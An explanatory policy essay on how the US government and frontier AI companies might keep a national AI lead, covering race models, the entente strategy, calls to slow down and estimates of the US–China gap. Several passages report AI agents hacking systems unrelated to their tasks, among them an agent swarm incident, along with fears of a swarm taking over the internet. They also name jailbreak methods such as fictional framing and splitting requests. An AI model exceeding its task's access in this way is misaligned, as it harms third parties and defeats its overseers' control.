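# How governments and AI companies can work together to protect a national AI lead and set global rules against AI misuse

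## What is being proposed, and by whom?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Private companies build them, and the companies with the strongest ones are American: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A model that can write software or explain a laboratory method can also help someone break into a hospital's network, and perhaps make a weapon. Since 2024, several company leaders, US officials and policy researchers have proposed that the government and the leading companies work together to keep the United States ahead in AI. The country would then use its lead to set international rules on how people may use these systems and how companies and governments watch for abuse.

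In this debate, a national lead is how far one country's best AI models are ahead of another's, usually measured in months. Most of the proposals concern the United States' lead over China, because the leading companies are American and their closest competitors are Chinese. The government of any country with a strong AI industry could attempt what they propose.

### The proposal, step by step

Written out in full, the proposal is a chain of four steps.

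1. The government helps its companies lead. It can speed up permits for data centers and power plants, fund research, and remove regulations that slow developers down.
2. Government and companies together keep the lead from being copied. The companies guard their models against theft. The government warns them about spies and applies export controls, which are laws that require a government license before certain goods, software or knowledge may go to foreigners.
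3. They watch for misuse. Companies look out for customers who are trying to cause harm, and government specialists test new models for dangerous abilities.
4. The leading country gets others to adopt similar rules. It can offer its chips and models to countries that join, and put pressure on those that do not.

Supporters expect each step to make the next one possible. A company can monitor how people use a model only if it runs on computers the company controls, so theft of the model would defeat the third step as well as the second. A government with no advantage in models or chips has little to offer those who accept its rules.

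Few people propose the whole chain in exactly this form. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, focuses on the middle of it. Its researchers recommend fairly cheap measures: intelligence agencies should share threat information with AI companies, companies should disclose more about their models, and government should help develop good risk-management practices. The researchers say little about other countries, except that good practice at home might spare US companies some foreign regulation.

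The versions differ most at the fourth step. The main statement of US policy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), sets a largely commercial and strategic international goal, which is for allies to build on American chips, models and standards. An executive order of the same day, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aims to ensure that American "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". This differs from a common set of rules against misuse, because a country could buy American chips without adopting any rule about what its citizens may do with them.

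### Weights, compute and safeguards

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between these units are called the model's weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, until the model does well. The finished weights are numbers stored in computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model without the developer. For example, a spy who copied Claude's weights from Anthropic's servers could run Claude without an Anthropic account.

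Most users never have access to a model's weights. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the text goes to computers that OpenAI controls, which send back an answer. This makes ChatGPT a hosted model, which means the provider can see requests, refuse them, and close the account of someone who keeps making bad ones.

With an open-weight model, the developer puts the weights online for anyone to download. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company could run such a model on its own computers. The White House gives sensitive data as one reason to encourage open-weight models, along with their value to startups and academic researchers, and hopes that American ones will become global standards. But criminals can also run these models privately. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the fullest international review of the evidence, finds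 that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after release, that users can remove its protections more easily, and that misuse is harder to trace. So spreading open-weight models may serve the first and last steps of the chain while making the third harder.

Compute means the chips and data centers that developers use to train and run models. A cloud company that rents several thousand chips to a startup for a month is selling compute. Developing a leading model takes a lot of compute, as well as data and scarce specialists. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Chips are also easier to stop at a border than ideas are, because customs officers can physically seize them.

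Safeguards are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. If someone asks a hosted model how to make nerve gas, it should refuse because its developer trained it to, and a separate filter may block the answer if the training fails. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, such as presenting the question as a scene from a novel or splitting it into small questions that each look harmless. Such attacks had become more difficult by early 2026, but rephrasing a request or splitting it up still sometimes worked, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers therefore use several safeguards together, hoping that if one fails, another will stop the attack.

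### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse here means the deliberate use of an AI system by a person, group or state to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into three categories. The first, malicious use, is the same as misuse. The second, malfunction, covers unintended harm from a system that produces false information, writes faulty code or, in the extreme case, operates outside anyone's control. The third, systemic risk, covers the effects of very wide use by people with ordinary intentions, such as lost jobs or weaker critical thinking.

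The difference between misuse and malfunction is intent. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) breaks into a company's computers, it is misuse if a criminal told the agent to do it and a malfunction if the agent did it while carrying out a routine job for an engineer elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed malfunctions of this kind, in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems, according to a Reuters report cited in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

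The remedies differ as well. Screening customers and their requests may catch criminals, but it does very little about an agent that goes wrong while an honest customer is using it. In practice, governments and companies often address both problems together. For example, the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes controls for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as controls to stop models from gaining access to technical systems in unintended ways, as IANS reported in *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

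Much AI misuse is harmful but not catastrophic. There is solid evidence that people already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, but there are no good figures on how often. The proposal for a national lead is based mainly on rarer and much larger harms: large cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The White House also lists radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons among the national security risks. CSET notes that OpenAI's own framework for severe risks covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as AI systems that improve themselves, which is not a form of misuse.

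Cyberattack is the better documented of these dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-associated attackers are using general-purpose AI in their operations. They could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Their evidence stops in December 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities.

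The case is less direct for biological and chemical weapons. Models can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out in testing that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The tests did not show that the models would do so. An attacker would still need materials, and Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how much of an obstacle that remains.

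### Who would have to take part

The frontier companies come first because they hold the model weights and see users' requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models, as are the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

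Chip makers and cloud providers control compute. Nvidia and AMD design advanced AI chips. The White House says the United States and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many parts of chipmaking, and export controls depend on that. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own huge data centers and rent them out, so they know which customers are using a lot of compute. These companies have not all made the same promises. The Hindustan Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting in September 2026 but did not sign the accord. Nvidia's chief executive signed it, but AMD's did not.

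On the government side, the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, knows how hostile states break into networks. The Department of Homeland Security plans for emergencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Some knowledge exists only inside government. CSET notes that the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons already checks Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, which private testers could hardly do with public information. Britain also has a testing body, the AI Security Institute.

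US allies have less bargaining power than they would like. The European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", even with France's more ambitious projects, would supply perhaps 2 percent of the world's compute once they open in 2027, while the United States has about three-quarters, according to *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House. The paper criticizes the US plan for treating allies as customers rather than partners. Washington still needs their help with export controls. The White House wants allies to copy US controls and not to "backfill", that is, sell China what American firms may not, and it names tariffs among the tools to use if they do.

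On July 26, 2025, three days after the US Action Plan came out, Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced a 13-point plan for coordinating AI policy worldwide. It emphasizes infrastructure, an open ecosystem and help for countries with less access to digital technology, according to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Countries that the United States hopes to bring into its rules can therefore compare the American and Chinese offers.

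### From Altman's article to the White House accord

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known early case for the idea in the *Washington Post* on July 25, 2024. He described a choice between a global AI advanced by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, and wrote that "there is no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) summarizes his four requests: strong security, so that a US-led coalition keeps its lead; far more data centers and power plants; a "commercial diplomacy policy" on export controls and foreign investment; and new models for setting world norms. He pointed to ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, as an example for the last.

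Altman's proposal includes three of the four steps in the chain but leaves out watching for misuse by the coalition's own customers. The misuse he described was by governments, which might use AI to hold on to power or develop new cyberweapons. His company also stood to gain from much of what he proposed, and GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described a "general undertone" that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. A few months later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a similar "entente" of democracies.

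A year after Altman's article, on July 23, 2025, much of this became government policy in the White House's Action Plan. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. It rests on the belief that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". One principle in its introduction is to keep malicious actors from misusing or stealing American AI and to monitor for unforeseen risks, so the third step is now present. The White House was much less friendly to existing international efforts because it thought too many of them had favored burdensome regulation or reflected the influence of Chinese companies.

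The arrangements of 2026 mostly concern the testing and control of models at home.

- In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, and its hacking abilities set off the government measures that followed.
- On June 2, President Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily give the government access to certain powerful models up to 30 days before release, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).
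- On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them away from the public; the Center for American Progress regards this as the moment when "voluntary" lost its meaning.
- On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request.
- In early August, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which the administration did not publish, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.
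- On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls and outside audits and has no legal force.
- On October 4, Trump announced a federal task force to keep the country ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.
- On December 3, the signatories of the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

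## Why might a national lead help prevent catastrophe, and why might it not?

The argument for a national lead has five premises:

1. Someone will build much more powerful AI, whatever any one country decides.
2. It matters who gets there first.
3. A country that is well ahead has time to make its systems safe before others catch up.
4. It also has the bargaining power to bring other countries into common rules.
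5. It will use the time and the power well.

The first two, if true, give a reason to compete. But whether competing makes a catastrophe less likely depends on the other three, and critics have disputed all of them.

### The entente strategy

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. The coalition would then have military superiority, and it would offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to countries that supported its aims. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and accepting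 the offer. Amodei thought that even a temporary advantage could be enough, but he called the plan his "current guess" and expected it to be very difficult.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called stopping AI or slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable", but he thought a slight slowdown was possible. If democracies denied China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, he argued, they could use the resulting buffer to build AI more carefully and still stay comfortably ahead. Industry standards and a common legal framework would restrain the race between companies within the democracies.

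The strategy is aimed mainly at hostile governments. Amodei relies on other measures to stop terrorists, such as filters on models, transparency laws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A lead would help against terrorists only indirectly, by making it more likely that the best models belong to companies that have such filters.

### Would someone else build it?

Amodei argues that powerful AI is inevitable because the recipe for it is simple. In his view, if one company declined to build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a promise from them to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all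 mental work at least as well as people can. Several of the groups dismissed safety concerns.

Having a research program is far from having a frontier model, though. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories pursuing frontier AI. Amodei himself calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck. If withholding them can delay China by years, powerful AI will not appear everywhere at once.

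The followers also depend on the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride behind a leader to escape the wind. They train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods American companies have already proved, and read American research. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be about twice as far behind without this. So if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would probably slow down somewhat too. How soon these systems are built depends a good deal on what the leaders do, though it is plausible that someone will build them eventually.

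### Does it matter who is first?

Anthropic's most concrete example is its own Mythos model, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it and could have broken further into American infrastructure. The Firefox fixes are good evidence that a head start can help defenders, but they depended on Anthropic's choice to give defenders access first. Another company in the same country could have put an equally capable model on general sale.

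The larger claims are harder to test. Authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. Amodei adds that each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever is ahead when this process takes hold may extend their lead.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country has to lead on, by how much and for how long. He asks how a slightly better model turns into military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances. Anthropic partly agrees. It says the competition has no finish line, and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster in its economy and security services.

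Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to override all those other factors. I find this second objection harder to answer.

Which country leads in AI matters less when the threat comes from criminals and terrorists, because they need only a model that is good enough and that nobody is monitoring. A lead can delay their access to such a model, and defenders can use that time.

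### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is the level of AI it has reached, and its safety range is the highest level it can handle safely. Capability research raises the frontier, and safety research raises the range. When the frontier is about to pass the range, the developer has to hold back. It may feel unable to do that with a rival just behind, so a lead should help.

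One objection to racing for a lead is that it uses up the time the lead is supposed to provide. If a country rushes from one level of AI capability to the next in six months instead of twelve, researchers lose six months in which they could have studied systems at the lower level. The country makes up for the lost time only if it later pauses development for at least six months, which it may not do.

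The best reply is that slowing down is more useful when models are strong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a country should hurry while models are weak and use the time it gains to slow down once they are strong. That is reasonable, but it only works if the country does then slow down.

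### Tegmark's critique

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI research group at MIT, wrote *The Hopium Wars* in reply to Amodei's 2024 essay. He argues that if the West pursues the entente Amodei proposed, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" rather than an ordinary arms race, because both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it.

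He expects that to happen. Companies spend much more on making AI capable than on making it controllable, and he thinks most of their safety training teaches models not to say bad things rather than not to want them.

Tegmark instead proposes quickly developing "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals, such as driving cars or finding drugs. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show, with numbers, that it was safe, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines, and then to press the rest of the world to follow. His plan also has powerful countries setting rules for everyone else, but it doesn't require one country to win first.

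The comparison with medicines leaves out competition between countries. A government wants its own medicines to be safe whatever other countries do, but it may accept a dangerous AI system if it believes a rival is about to build one.

One reader of Tegmark's essay suggested that the real disagreement is over which is worse, losing control of AI or living under permanent authoritarian rule. If loss of control is likely whoever wins, there is little point in winning. But if a year or two of careful work could prevent it, a lead that allows time for that work is very valuable.

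### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. Each team's capability, *c*, is how fast it could go without precautions, and ranges from 0 to some maximum. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its final speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins.

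The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does no harm, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If the leader's safety level is *s* and the enmity between the teams is *e*, the follower's expected gain from letting the leader win is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also roughly its expected gain from overtaking. The follower does better by overtaking if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), that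 is, if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. So the leader chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.6 and the enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety level of just under 0.3. The follower would then expect a payoff of just under 0.3 from winning, compared with 0.25 from letting the leader win, so it would overtake, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 70%.

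The chance of disaster for other values is as follows.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

A larger lead makes the race safer, as supporters of the entente say. But halving the enmity between the rivals helps exactly as much as doubling the lead, and a policy that doubles both makes the race no safer. This is a problem for a strategy that aims to isolate the other side, because isolation could increase enmity.

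Also, the lead that matters in the model is a team's lead over its closest rival, whatever that rival's nationality. Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so being well ahead of China does not by itself let Anthropic slow down. The national lead becomes the relevant one only if the American companies agree on common limits or the government imposes them. This seems to me the strongest reason for government and companies to work together on safety.

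The risk also depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and an enmity of 0.5. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety, because cutting corners has a certain downside and an uncertain benefit. If each team knows only its own capability, the average chance of disaster is about 56%. If each knows both, it is about 42%, because a team that knows it is far ahead can take more care over safety. Knowledge of capabilities therefore makes the race more dangerous than complete ignorance, although at this level of enmity, knowing both teams' capabilities is safer than each team knowing only its own.

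Each team in *Racing to the Precipice* chooses only once, so the model doesn't justify companies hiding their progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance as they go. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a moderate pace. They keep racing indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high.

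*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little evidence from real people. Participants in a race game chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Their general appetite for risk did not explain the pattern alone. A game is a poor stand-in for a company or a government, but the result suggests a risk that the 2016 model leaves out, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a lagging country can also cause one, a bigger lead may make the leader more careful and the laggard more reckless.

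### Does a lead bring bargaining power?

Anthropic believes that talks with China on AI safety will go best when the United States has a large advantage, and that democracies need a lead to get favorable terms. But those terms may be too favorable for China to accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He still wants the United States to have leverage, because he thinks it must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

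China's public response to Amodei's proposals has been hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run *Global Times* called his September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). These statements are weak evidence about what China would sign, because governments often privately discuss proposals they have publicly denounced.

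*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, draws on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The article says Amodei's plan fits this outcome, since he expects China to keep going and wants export controls to stop it from catching up. According to the article, the model shows that making the laggard more afraid of a catastrophe can change this outcome, but reducing its chip supply does not have the same effect. Sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing might therefore do more good than another round of export controls.

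Countries may need very little leverage to secure some rules. Amodei is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he sees some chance of global restraint on biological weapons because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. Rivals' interests overlap most in preventing misuse by terrorists. A lead seems more necessary for rules that would limit governments' own actions.

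### Would the leader use it well?

Amodei warns that democracies could also misuse a lead in AI. In his January essay, he ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors most likely to use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party. He ranks AI companies fourth, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. He worries about democracies because repression used to need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom would refuse, whereas a handful of people could operate an army of drones.

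He would therefore forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. He also suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee autonomous weapons, and he wants close scrutiny of AI companies and their ties to government.

A critic in Current Affairs argues that this is still a story of good democracies against bad autocracies. The critic points out that Amodei is offering his technology to the world's most lethal military, under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission. The usual reply is that American leaders answer to courts, elections and a free press, and Chinese leaders do not. That may be a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it is not evidence that the United States would use its lead to prevent catastrophes. The limits Amodei wants are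 mostly proposals.

### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for using the lead to slow AI development. On September 12 he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

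Amodei's plan has three steps and would not stop training. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time well.

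Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said they agreed, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support. These companies are each other's closest competitors, so their agreement is what one would hope for under the race model.

President Trump refused, telling reporters that "We're leading China in AI" and "whoever wins AI wins". He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but said that negative forces were bringing up things that would not happen. He later called the fears a hoax and a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

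The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports objections from two other prominent figures. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected that the companies wanted rules that would hamper newer rivals and feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He told them that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission.

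Sacks is right that AI companies could slow down. But if one company slows down alone, a competitor takes its place and releases an equally dangerous model a little later. Sacks may also be right to suspect the motives behind the warnings, but the warnings could still be true.

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that rushed regulation could give China an advantage, while Representative Ro Khanna wanted a full pause on self-improving AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

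### Is a lead any use if nobody spends it?

Amodei and Trump both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but Amodei wants tighter chip controls so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead, while Trump sees slowing down as a threat to that lead. The race model assumes that a leader uses its whole lead to make the technology safer, because it fears a disaster and knows how much it can slow down and still stay ahead. A leader who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to use the lead this way, so a longer lead would not make the technology safer.

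The United States might be able to give up some of its lead with less risk than Trump supposes. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how much democracies can slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, compute replaces researchers, so the country with more compute can move faster when it chooses to. Parrack also considers what could go wrong: China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the United States might fall behind through misjudgment.

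ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that limiting the compute American companies may use, or their use of AI to automate research, would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer before release might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese developers would have less to copy in the meantime.

A lead has some value even if the United States refuses to use it to slow down AI development. Defenders can get new hacking tools before attackers do, and the United States can still offer its chips and models to countries that accept its rules. But it has less to offer China, because it cannot agree to slow down in exchange for Chinese restraint.

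In practice the administration accepts some delay. The June order provides for voluntary early access of up to 30 days, which gives the government time to find dangerous abilities and warn the people who would have to defend against them. This delay does not slow work inside the companies, and it is far shorter than the year or two Amodei wants.

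## How large is the lead, and how long does it last?

Amodei's plan for slowing down depends on the size of the lead. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese or open-weight models three to ten months behind the best American ones, which is less than the extra year or two he hopes for. Qian recounts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington said the United States should get further ahead before slowing down, but none had a clear answer when asked how far.

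### Four kinds of lead

Most estimates of the lead compare publicly available models, because anyone can test them. But companies finish models some time before they release them. When only Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos, for example, most people could not buy the best American model. If American companies start holding their models back for longer, Chinese companies will seem to be catching up even if neither side's actual progress has changed. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, and outsiders do not know how good either side's unreleased models are.

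A lead in compute is measured as a ratio rather than in months. Parrack puts the US lead over China at about nine to one. Qian argues that China's main constraint is its shortage of advanced chips and memory, and that electricity can't make up for it. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. The Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) has reportedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centers that rent chips to Chinese customers.

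China may already be ahead in some kinds of use. According to Technically, a newsletter about software, Alibaba's Qwen models had more downloads in February 2026 than their next eight competitors combined, and developers had downloaded them more than a billion times by that March. These figures favor open-weight models, though, because people use ChatGPT without downloading the model. Military use is even harder to compare, because armed forces seldom publish how well their AI systems work.

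### How a score becomes a number of months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method, which is to find the day when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a fixed index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out since. The gap grows by a day every day and shrinks when the follower releases a better model, so an estimate made on release day understates the usual gap.

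A lag measured by looking back also doesn't show how long the follower will take to match today's best model. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on December 3, and Moonshot may need more or less than 93 days to reach that score.

CAISI, the US government's testing center, uses a more elaborate method borrowed from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model's ability is *θ* and a task's difficulty is *δ*, the chance that the model solves the task is

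1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)), where *e* is about 2.718.

A model therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts ability on a scale where each 200-point increase triples the odds of success.

CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model has an even chance of success. CAISI put the lag at eight months because DeepSeek's model did about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

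### What can distort the figure

On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model was only about two months behind. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but DeepSeek's scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private programming test, and 32% to 71% on a set of hacking problems. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

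Other evidence suggests that public tests make followers look better. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, finds a gap of roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and can choose which results to advertise. When every model gets nearly full marks, a test can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one.

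Some reports give the gap in points or percentages instead of months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Converting such a figure into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

The tests also change. In November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which had recently changed its method. Raschka used a different index of the company's, designed for comparing models over time, but a single scale may still not suit every generation of models. Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that uses different tests for each era, counts the same release as the point when open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model.

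### The latest estimates

Raschka's figure of about three months is among the shortest. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On its index of general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

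Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, instead measured how long a human expert would need to complete the hacking tasks that models can do, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

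| Date (2026) | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open and closed models, hacking | 5.7 months |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |
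| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 3 months |

These figures differ partly because they cover different models and abilities. Even a single model can be further behind on some tasks than on others. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, but it makes sense that a follower would be further behind on long tasks, where mistakes add up.

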